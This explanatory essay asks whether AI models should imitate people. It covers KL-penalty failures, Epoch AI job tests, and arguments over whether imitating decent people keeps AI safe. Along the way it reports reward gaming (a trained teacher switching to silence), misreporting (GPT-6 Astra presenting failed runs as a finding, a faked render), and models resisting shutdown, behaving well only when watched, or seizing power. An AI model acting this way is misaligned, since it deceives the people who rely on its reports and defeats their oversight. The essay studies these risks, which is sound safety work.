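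The guarantee weakens when choices follow one another. If people take each step of a harmful five-step plan one time in 100, the chance of the whole plan is one in 10 billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with q at 0.1, can make every step ten times as likely and the whole plan 100,000 times as likely. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on the trusted distribution. If a language model stands in for the fundraisers and writes the tax letter once in 1,000 times, the expected cost starts at £1,000 instead of £10.

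### Staying close to an imitator

During post-training, reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high-scoring outputs. Developers often add a similar restraint, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the model close to the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can fail when the base model is only an imitation of people the developers trust.

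Suppose that people in some job never delete the records of their mistakes. Limited data can't rule out deletion in a new situation, so an imitator trained on it gives deletion a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's is only about 0.01 nats. An agent penalised for diverging from the imitator can then make deletion certain while diverging from it by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The agent's divergence from people is infinite, because they never delete the records. Training keeps the imitator close to people and the penalty keeps the agent fairly close to the imitator, but neither keeps the agent close to people. If the penalty allows 10 nats of divergence, the agent can make certain anything that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times.

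Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could delete the records 1 per cent of the time even if the imitator were perfect. A KL penalty would rule out deletion in that case.

More training data helps surprisingly little. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that predicts people's behaviour using every computable explanation of it, with more weight on the simple ones. One explanation is that people will behave as they always have until some unprecedented event, and will then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. This fits all past behaviour, so the imitator must give it some probability, which the agent can exploit once the event occurs. How far the agent must diverge from the imitator to do so depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented,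 but their number falls so slowly that the safe limit on divergence hardly rises.

Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original model as the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. That program rated an empty reply as neutral, giving it half the maximum score. When the teacher was allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation, it used much of that allowance early on to switch to silence, and the student fell silent too. After that, staying silent added almost no divergence. A teacher limited to 10 nats did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time.

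Averaged over the whole transcript, 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token, roughly the excess loss the scaling law gave for a model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is loose because the two figures measure divergence in opposite directions, but it shows how much behaviour can change within a small average gap. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the average fell further, but silence became no less common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

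A silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to show the full failure that their theorem describes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem relies on. It does confirm that an agent can make a habit of something the imitator would rarely do.

As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one explanation predicts that people would send an email 90 per cent of the time and wait 10 per cent, and another predicts 20 and 80, the imitator sends the email 20 per cent of the time, waits 10 per cent and asks a person for help the other 70. As long as the true explanation is in the set, an agent that stays close to this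 imitator is at least as close to people. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and staying that close to people could reduce an agent's ability to outperform them.

### Horizon and search in a tolerance

A tolerance set for single answers is therefore incomplete. It also has to specify how many steps the model may take before someone checks its work, and how much optimisation the outputs go through.

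Suppose one in 100,000 of a hospital model's draft prescriptions contains a dangerous dose. If the hospital always uses the first draft, it stays within the limit of one in 50,000 that applied without a pharmacist. If new software picks the highest-scoring of 20 drafts, and the score favours the dangerous ones, the risk can rise to one in 5,000, although the model hasn't changed. A treatment plan with 30 such choices would then have up to a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a dangerous dose. The hospital could instead set a limit of one dangerous plan in 1,000 and allow at most ten choices between checks and four drafts per choice. At the same rate of dangerous drafts, the risk between checks would be at most one in 2,500.

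Reinforcement learning has no simple equivalent of the number of drafts. The trained model's total divergence from the version the hospital tested gives a rough idea of how much training could have changed its behaviour, but only new tests can show whether the dangerous doses have become more common.

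## What if the job needs a good result, not a human one?

Someone who pays for a tax return wants it to be correct, and usually doesn't care whether an accountant would have filled it in the same way. Most paid work doesn't require a model to be like a person, and being like a person isn't enough to do it well, because a perfect imitation of the average person who writes about tax online would make that person's mistakes. By late 2026, the best models could beat recruited experts at some well-defined research tasks but still fell short of one employer's standard on more open-ended work. Their abilities have grown faster than their likeness to people, which has declined on one measure.

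### One-sided and two-sided tolerances

The engineer's condition for a good enough model, |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ ε, has a two-sided tolerance, because it rules out errors in both directions. A supermarket that uses a model to predict how many shoppers will misread a label gets a wrong answer if the model misreads it too rarely as well as too often. But if f measures the quality of the work, only a shortfall matters:

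E_Q[f] ≥ E_P[f] − ε

Here P stands for the people who do the job now and Q for the model. This tolerance is one-sided.

Suppose a firm's bookkeepers enter 98 per cent of invoices correctly, and ε is one percentage point. To replace them, a model has to get at least 97 per cent right, and 100 would be better. But if researchers use the model in place of the bookkeepers to study how bookkeeping errors spread, it has to get between 97 and 99 per cent right, so a model that never makes a mistake would be unsuitable.

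Medicine uses both kinds. A generic drug has an upper limit as well as a lower one because too much can also do harm. But a trial of a new antibiotic may only have to show that the drug doesn't cure many fewer patients than the old one, and curing more wouldn't count against it.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' work. It gave them 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

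In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each model by the percentage of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that its output met. They explain that only a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

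A model can meet 82 per cent of requirements on average and still fail every task, because a piece of work passes only if it meets all its requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.65, it would meet all ten about 1 per cent of the time.

An employer can still use an imperfect draft, but someone has to find and fix the faults. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a forerunner of these tests, the researcher Anson Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that he thought it better to start from scratch. By then, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations.

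In the research tasks of the November test, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, according to Hong. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In a serious example of such a fault from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

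*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a fake render by GPT-5.5. A reader who didn't check the setup could easily have believed it was real, and an AI judge might have too. Detecting the fake required opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry, which a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do. A one-sided tolerance, which accepts work that differs from a human's only if it is at least as good, therefore depends on having someone who can recognise good work.

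The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is surprising because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. One likely reason for the gap is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Luck may also explain part of the gap, since a test that people grade by hand can't include very many tasks.

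Another test of professional work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law and chip design, but finds it bad at software engineering. An employer with a particular job in mind can't learn much from either test's average score.

Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making. It dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That success rate is good enough here, presumably because an employee can spot a bad chart quickly.

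### Results that beat the experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing which experiments to run, and models did much better. Each of the eight tasks was a problem in AI development, such as selecting training data, and came with a program that scored any solution. The researcher, either a model or a person, described an experiment in words. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments on a single AI chip and reported the results. The researcher then planned the next experiment, and this continued for up to 40 hours of chip time.

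Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts, who weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, which is like reaching their final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

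The leading models didn't work much like the experts. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway, and it put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

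None of the 540 model solutions classified for Jaffe and Sherburn's study, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component new to the literature, so a lack of invention didn't distinguish models from people on these tasks.

The scoring program matters more. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts knew how the scoring worked. Still, it may explain why models do worse at Epoch, where nobody can get a quick, reliable score for a half-finished report. Models also did less well on InnovationEval, Epoch's own test of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence.

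Mathematics is the clearest case of work that doesn't need to look human. An OpenAI system produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November 2026. OpenAI had not yet released the written version, which is 1,147 pages long. Lean, the checking program, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, regardless of whether a mathematician would have thought of it. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted proved.

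### Predicting words better than readers do

Greater ability can make a model worse at imitating people. People tend to slow down when they read a word they didn't expect. Psychologists can measure how unexpected a word is for a language model by its surprisal, −log q, which is also the training loss on that word. They then check how well surprisal predicts the time people spend on each word. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that over the last few years, as models have become better at predicting text, they have become worse at predicting reading times.

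They argue that current models predict the next word much better than human readers do, because the models have seen far more text, remember more of it, and have a stronger short-term memory for what they are reading. Suppose a novel names a ship on page 3 and doesn't mention it again until page 90. A model that still has page 3 in its input might give the name a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.1 nats. A reader who has half forgotten the ship might give it 0.01, a surprisal of 4.6 nats. The model therefore predicts that she will read straight past the name, but she stops to remember what it refers to.

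This is compatible with the claim that training pushes a model towards people, because it pushes the model towards writers rather than readers. The novelist knows the name of the ship before the reader does. A model with zero KL divergence from the writers of all the world's books would therefore predict their words far too well to be a good model of one reader.

Oh and Linzen recommend building models with human-like memory and running new experiments to measure how well the models match people. Such a model would suit a publisher who wants to know which sentences readers will struggle with. The superhuman model is better for suggesting the next word of an email.

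### Expecting people to be rational

Models can also overestimate how rational people are, as Ryan Liu and colleagues found. Suppose a bet on a coin toss pays £110 for heads and costs £100 for tails. The bet gains £5 on average, so a model that expects people to go by the average would predict that they accept. Many people would refuse, because the thought of losing £100 bothers them more than the thought of winning £110 pleases them.

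Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, looked at how models change their beliefs. They took criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had models such as GPT-5 play the court. The model received the evidence in three stages and judged the defendant's guilt after each. Without instructions on how to reason, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. People depart from the rule in regular ways, and one model from economics describes several of these departures with two exponents:

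new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

The strength of the evidence is its probability if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. In this invented example, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, and a witness's statement is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent.

| Juror | α | β | Probability of guilt |
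|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Gives the evidence too little weight | 1 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Gives the starting odds too little weight | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |

A lawyer who had practised only on the first juror would be unprepared for the second.

When Cheng and colleagues put the equations in the prompt, large models could imitate jurors like these but small models couldn't. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the small models for following the equations cut their errors by 26.5 per cent on exponents and other settings outside the training range. Small models that practised persuading several kinds of decision-maker shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that practised only on followers of Bayes' rule. These results show that models can follow a theory of how people reason, so the simulated jurors can be no more realistic than that theory.

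### How checkable tasks pull a model away from imitation

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward human-like biases. Developers more often use it to reward correct answers, and that reward does nothing to keep the model similar to people.

Suppose people solve a certain kind of problem by the textbook method 90 per cent of the time and by an unusual method 10 per cent of the time, and a base model has learned to do the same. The model gets the right answer in 20 per cent of its attempts with the textbook method and 80 per cent with the unusual one. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The unusual method succeeds four times as often, so each round multiplies the odds that the model uses it by four.

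| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the unusual method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |

After four rounds the model gets three times as many answers right, so it has improved by a one-sided standard. But it has got much worse by a two-sided standard, because the KL divergence between people's choice of method and the model's has risen from zero to 2.7 nats.

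Real models show a similar split in the tests by Wu and colleagues, where the models' likeness to people lagged behind their ability in mathematics and coding. They matched people least well on experiments that used video, where the best model accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in people's average answers. Answers from one half of the participants accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the other half's.

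Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained by imitation. If that base model would try some method only once in a billion attempts, a million practice attempts will almost certainly not include it, so the program that checks the answers can't reward it.

### Does imitation level off at human ability?

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an online essay from 2023, argues that imitation alone can't take models far beyond people. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability.) A bigger base model portrays an average person more accurately, but that person is still average. The essay allows that such a model might write an encyclopedia article in one pass, when a group of people would need many drafts. It might also extrapolate from people with IQs of 80 to 160 to a character with an IQ of perhaps 240. These numbers are guesses, and it isn't clear that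 an IQ of 240 means anything.

According to the essay, these cleverer characters would have to write a new internet for the next model to learn from if they were to get further. The next model would need at least 2.4 times as many weights and, by the Chinchilla scaling law, 2.4 times as much text. Each piece of text would also take 2.4 times as much computing to write, so the total would be 2.4², or about 5.8, times the computing needed to generate the present internet at the ordinary human level. Every later step would multiply the computing again, so progress could slow down instead of speeding up.

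The author soon added an exception. Where a program can quickly check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and perhaps coding, a model could produce its own training data and far surpass people. The author suggests that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might therefore arrive long before equally capable AI scientists, because finding out whether a scientific claim is right and valuable takes much longer.

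Three years later, the exception looks more important than the rule. Much of the progress since 2023 came from post-training, including reinforcement learning, so developers didn't have to wait for a new internet's worth of data. The Yang–Mills proof is in a field where programs can check answers, and Epoch's models also did best on clearly defined tasks. The claim about pure imitation remains largely untested because nobody now relies on imitation alone.

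The speed of progress also depends on what one measures. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the leading models' efficiency, or how soon they reach a good solution, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The author doubted that training on checkable tasks could be extended to everything a scientist does. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent at Epoch, which suggests that models can become quite good at work that no program can grade, though human ratings during post-training may be part of the reason.

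### Jobs with both kinds of tolerance

In many jobs, a model can differ from humans in some ways as long as it does no worse, but must stay close to them in others, usually because the work is for people or about them.

| Use | Has to be at least as good as people | Has to match people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Validity of every step | Nothing |
| Replacing a poll | Nothing | The share who hold each opinion |
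| Designing a chart | Accuracy of the figures | What a reader can take in at a glance |
| Teaching arithmetic | Correctness of the answers | The mistakes a pupil is likely to make |
| Preparing a lawyer for trial | Knowledge of the law | How jurors weigh evidence |

When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic, the model included so much information that the graphic didn't communicate effectively. A chart can be drawn in any way that works, but what works depends on the limits of human attention, so the designer has to judge those limits accurately.

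Training a model to give correct answers can make it worse at imitating people, and vice versa. For example, a model that always remembers to carry the 1 is better at arithmetic but worse at reproducing a nine-year-old's mistakes. A school that needs both abilities could use separate models, or ask one model to predict a pupil's answer instead of giving its own. It would still have to test those predictions on real pupils, because a model that overestimates how rational people are may predict too few mistakes.

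## Would a close enough imitation of a decent person be safe to trust?

Some safety researchers have wanted AI systems to resemble people because most people don't do terrible things. A system that does only what a decent bookkeeper would do won't empty her clients' accounts. This argument is fairly strong for a system that only imitates, but weaker for current assistants, which developers also train to get results. Even an exact copy of a decent person might behave badly with powers that no person has had.

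### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest proposal, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This is attractive because the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to write a list of forbidden acts. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that imitation is already in use, in translation systems that copy human translators and object-recognition systems that copy the people who label the pictures. If the user isn't good enough at a job, the system can copy the user working with the help of a simpler AI.

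The guarantee depends on an exact copy, though, and Christiano shows how badly an inexact one can go wrong. Suppose a woman is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as she does. If it always fails, its divergence from her is ln 20, or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because she never does that. By this measure, the best available imitation of a competent person is a robot that fails every time. (Language models minimise the divergence in the other direction. That is infinite whatever the robot does, since it can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so it gives no guidance at all.)

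The woman wants the blocks stacked slowly, which she never does herself. Christiano concludes that an inexact imitation comes with no guarantee, and that its users wouldn't even want the guarantee in cases like this one.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that the person being imitated could make the job easier. Hugh, a human, always does the task but tries to pass for the machine, while Arthur, the machine, tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, a second AI, guesses which is which. Hugh would soon learn to take ten seconds over the blocks, and Arthur could then copy him. Arthur has no reason to engineer a disaster, because he never tries to bring about any result in the world. If Eva can recognise a disaster, she will also know that Hugh didn't cause it, and Arthur will lose the round. But Arthur can learn only what both of them can do in the same way, so if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can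 only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more modestly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction, even if it weren't an exact copy. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so this behaviour should become less likely as the imitator improves. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the training could fail so badly.

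This avoids the problem with the blocks, because a robot that keeps dropping them is a poor but harmless copy. The imitator can make all sorts of small mistakes as long as it doesn't make an enormous one.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator might be dangerous. Several of these start from the fact that imitating people requires planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger observes that a competent imitator of human decisions should end up with something like the planning process behind them. The worry is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", and that an imitator that learned it might seize control of the world to make sure of the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule this out, because they show people working hard towards goals, such as publishing a paper, without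 trying to take over the world to achieve them.

Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this for the kind of planning humans do, but point out that a plan has no effect until someone carries it out. An imitator might work out how a person would use emails to get computers manufactured, and use the result only to predict her next sentence. If the imitator has an email account, software will send what it writes, but the emails are still predictions of what she would write.

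Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a more elaborate worry, originally about reinforcement learning. A planner with its own aims might form inside the network, imitate people perfectly during training so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue those aims once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would come to believe that it lives on Earth and has a future to wait for, since it has never seen its choices affect anything outside a short computation. They also doubt that it would survive training. Its only useful job would be to approve the human-like answer every time, and "a rock could do that", so training should put its weights to better use. They admit that this second point depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive.

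Branwen raised a stranger objection by imagining a model that comes to see itself as the villain in a story about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate continuation of the story wouldn't contain a plan that works.

Cohen and Hutter's replies make an accidental takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely. However, several depend on which explanation of the data is simplest, and nobody can yet measure that inside a real network. The conclusion also applies to very few systems in use. In a paper with colleagues on the weakness of KL penalties, Cohen and Hutter describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents. They think agents that plan over the long term pose a far greater risk than pure imitators, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

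### Ability and willingness

Grilo (2024) shared an early version of the paper in a forum post also called *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and the replies focused on its premises. Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. He wrote that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from this what people would do if they could. He expected imitators to be safe because they wouldn't have godlike powers. But he thought it unsound to rely on a system's weakness in the long run, since any system is safe if it is weak enough.

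Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it quietly instead of taking great risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because the extra money would add little to their happiness. A good imitator would share this attitude and would have to compete with many other imitators. Barnett agreed about the risks but disagreed that few people want that much power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and spend it.

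Barnett is right that the first premise is mainly evidence about ability. An accurate copy of a person would share her inability, but only until someone gave it abilities she lacks. The second premise is stronger, because even a tyrant usually wants people to rule. Barnett is also fairly confident that most people wouldn't choose extinction, though he notes that nobody has been able to choose it. The argument is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about tyranny.

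Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want mass death, including some religious extremists and radical environmentalists, and that a system imitating them could be an extinction risk. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models. He put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million and expected the leading models to stay well ahead of anything terrorists could train. His answer addresses only models that extremists train themselves. A base model learns to imitate extremists along with everyone else who writes, so its developer still has to make sure that nobody can get it to imitate an extremist.

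### Byrnes's two sources of ability

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of future AI that learns as a brain does, accepts that imitation makes current models fairly safe. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that this won't last. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.)

Random actions don't build companies or found new sciences, so Byrnes reasons that a system that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He sees only two that work well enough. One is consequentialism, which here means having a goal and searching for actions that achieve it, as chess programs and reinforcement learning agents do. The other is copying skilled people. Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of language models to copying, and he thinks the models aren't ruthless because most of the people they copy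 aren't.

A search for the best action has no such restraint. If a system's objective is to make a person happy, a powerful search may find that forcibly drugging her works best. If training punishes lies, the system may learn only to avoid being caught. Byrnes points out that people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant regularly saw this kind of behaviour.

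He concludes that superintelligence could arrive in two ways. In the first, language models keep relying on imitation and never get far enough beyond human knowledge, so some other design overtakes them. In the second, developers find a way to take language models further, which requires giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects a ruthless result either way, unless someone finds a technique to prevent it.

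Byrnes thought in February 2026 that the first path was more likely. The Yang–Mills proof and the large gains from post-training are evidence for the second. Byrnes's standard is higher than proving a theorem, since he wants to know whether models could keep inventing new fields, each building on the last, without human input. But if language models already get much of their ability from training on results, it matters a great deal whether that training makes them ruthless.

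### Whether human-like aims survive later training

Several commenters on Byrnes's post doubted that reinforcement learning would remove the human-like aims a model gains from imitation. One suggested that the model might keep those aims while getting better at achieving them. Another put the chance of this above 50 per cent if developers keep training the model's character alongside its skills, but was less confident about superintelligence. People also learn from results all their lives, and they usually interpret what they learn using values they already hold.

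Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checks whether they have made the kind of progress people have made since 30,000 BC. To build on their own discoveries, the models would have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to decide which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound. If they tested ideas against some objective, that objective would eventually shape everything they did, and the influence of the original human text would fade.

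The two sides disagree partly about how much such training rewards bad behaviour. Suppose a model uses a dishonest trick in one attempt out of 10,000, and developers train it on its successful attempts, as in the earlier example with the unusual method. If the trick succeeds four times as often as honest work, ten rounds of training raise its use to 99 per cent. If the checker usually catches the trick, and it succeeds only half as often as honest work, ten rounds reduce its use to about one attempt in 10 million. Training can therefore destroy or strengthen the model's human-like honesty, depending on how often the checker catches the trick.

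One commenter was hopeful that developers could catch a model that only pretended to be decent. Someone who pretended to care about his friends but exploited them whenever he could would soon lose them, because people are good at reading each other. Developers have more to go on than friends do, since they can record everything a model does, examine its internal activity and run the same situation many times. Byrnes doubted that this would work on a very capable system. Such a system could find out what its overseers were looking for and behave well whenever they might be watching, and training it against signs of bad thoughts might only teach it to hide them.

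Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because people pursue goals very effectively and mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes this restraint to social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats these instincts as a possible starting point for building safe AI, but nobody knows what code would produce them.

A model may also not need human-like aims to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that a system with alien motives can be safe if it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. Alien motives become a serious problem in a system that pursues long-term aims with extreme force, but Carlsmith notes that even slightly flawed human motives might be a problem there too. He doesn't think developers need to build such systems.

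### A decent person with great power

Suppose a model did stay like a person, and a developer had an exact copy of a decent woman. The copy would do whatever she would do, including in situations she has never faced, but nearly everything known about her decency comes from a life among colleagues who would notice a theft and police who would investigate it. Many people without these limits, including absolute monarchs and dictators, used their power terribly. One commenter on Byrnes's post wrote that even people who are far from sociopaths are often ruthless when they can get away with it.

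This record may make power look more corrupting than it is. Most dictators wanted power and fought for it, so they aren't a representative sample of decent people. They also had to fear losing it. According to another comment under the post, someone in secure command of a superintelligence could make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough. The commenter concedes that a sadist in that position could create a future worse than death. Security also removes one reason rulers have had to treat people well, so its overall effect is hard to guess. Byrnes gave no opinion on whether absolute power corrupts, but advised people to start with the historical record.

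### Many fast copies

Even without any special authority, an imitation of a person is in a different situation from the person, because it can be copied many times. Suppose a bookkeeper gets one chance a decade to steal without being caught, and takes one such chance in 1,000. The probability that she steals during a 40-year career is 0.4 per cent, and most employers would be happy to have her. Each year, a million copies of her would get 100,000 such chances and steal about 100 times.

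Her copies would also share her weaknesses. A fraudster who fools one bookkeeper may fail with the next, but a story that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. He can also practise on a copy that forgets each conversation, whereas the real bookkeeper would be suspicious by the third call. If each story has a one in 1,000 chance of working, he has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 calls.

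Speed makes it harder for anyone to step in. A copy that works around the clock at 100 times the real bookkeeper's speed does as much in 24 hours as she does in 300 eight-hour days. A manager who checks once a day might catch her first false entry before she made a second, but wouldn't catch the copy's first until it had done most of a year's work.

Byrnes also raises the possibility that people become kind only by growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed. If so, developers could hardly reproduce those conditions. They might copy an adult's kindness without recreating that upbringing, but they would still have to find out whether the copied kindness lasted.

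### A better character than average

But developers don't have to copy an ordinary person. If the persona selection model is right, post-training can give the assistant the character of someone who turns down power, reports her own mistakes and asks before doing anything irreversible. A commenter on Byrnes's post had in mind excellent scientists and entrepreneurs whose principles keep them away from dangerous work. Developers can also test the character with thousands of staged temptations and retrain it when it fails, which no employer could do with a bookkeeper. Choosing and training the character this way is a good answer to the complaint that many writers are dishonest or cruel. It also partly answers the problem of many copies, because the chosen character might steal far less often than the bookkeeper.

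Keeping unwanted human traits out is harder. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues think that training on human writing plausibly teaches models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, without anyone intending it. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. Training on people's ratings can make this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the raters, which can encourage flattery. They would rather an imitator not act at all, and propose a system that honestly predicts what people would do and what would follow, with no stake in the outcome. Any software that chooses actions would be separate, open to inspection and subject to the predictor's approval.

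Choosing a good character also doesn't settle how far the network behind it shares the character's aims, as the example of the actress among the drunks illustrated. There are also few true accounts of how a decent person handles enormous power, so a model playing a decent person has to extrapolate in the situations that worry people most.

### A limit on rare, severe acts

For trust, a tolerance has to limit how often a model does something severe, such as deleting a hospital's records. Average resemblance to a decent person is the wrong quantity. If s is the probability of a severe act in one task and N is the number of tasks, the requirement is

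s × N ≤ acceptable number of severe acts

Suppose an assistant carries out a billion tasks a day, and the public would accept one severe act in ten years. Then s can be at most one in 3.7 trillion.

Only a nearly perfect resemblance could guarantee this. A copy's rate of severe acts can exceed the person's by at most the total variation distance between them over a whole task. To keep that distance below one in 3.7 trillion by limiting the KL divergence, a developer would have to hold the divergence to at most about 10^−25 nats per task, whereas Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.16 nats per token.

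A model doesn't need to be anywhere near that close to be safe, but a small average divergence gives little reassurance, as with the confusion of milligrams and micrograms. If the assistant matched decent people perfectly except for a severe act in one task out of a million, its divergence from them would be about a millionth of a nat per task. At a billion tasks a day, it would still commit 1,000 severe acts daily.

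Nobody knows whether decent people meet this standard either. Someone who does 100 tasks a day for 60 years completes about 2 million. If none of them involved a severe act, her rate is probably below one in 700,000 tasks. A rate near that limit would be excellent for one person but far too high for the assistant.

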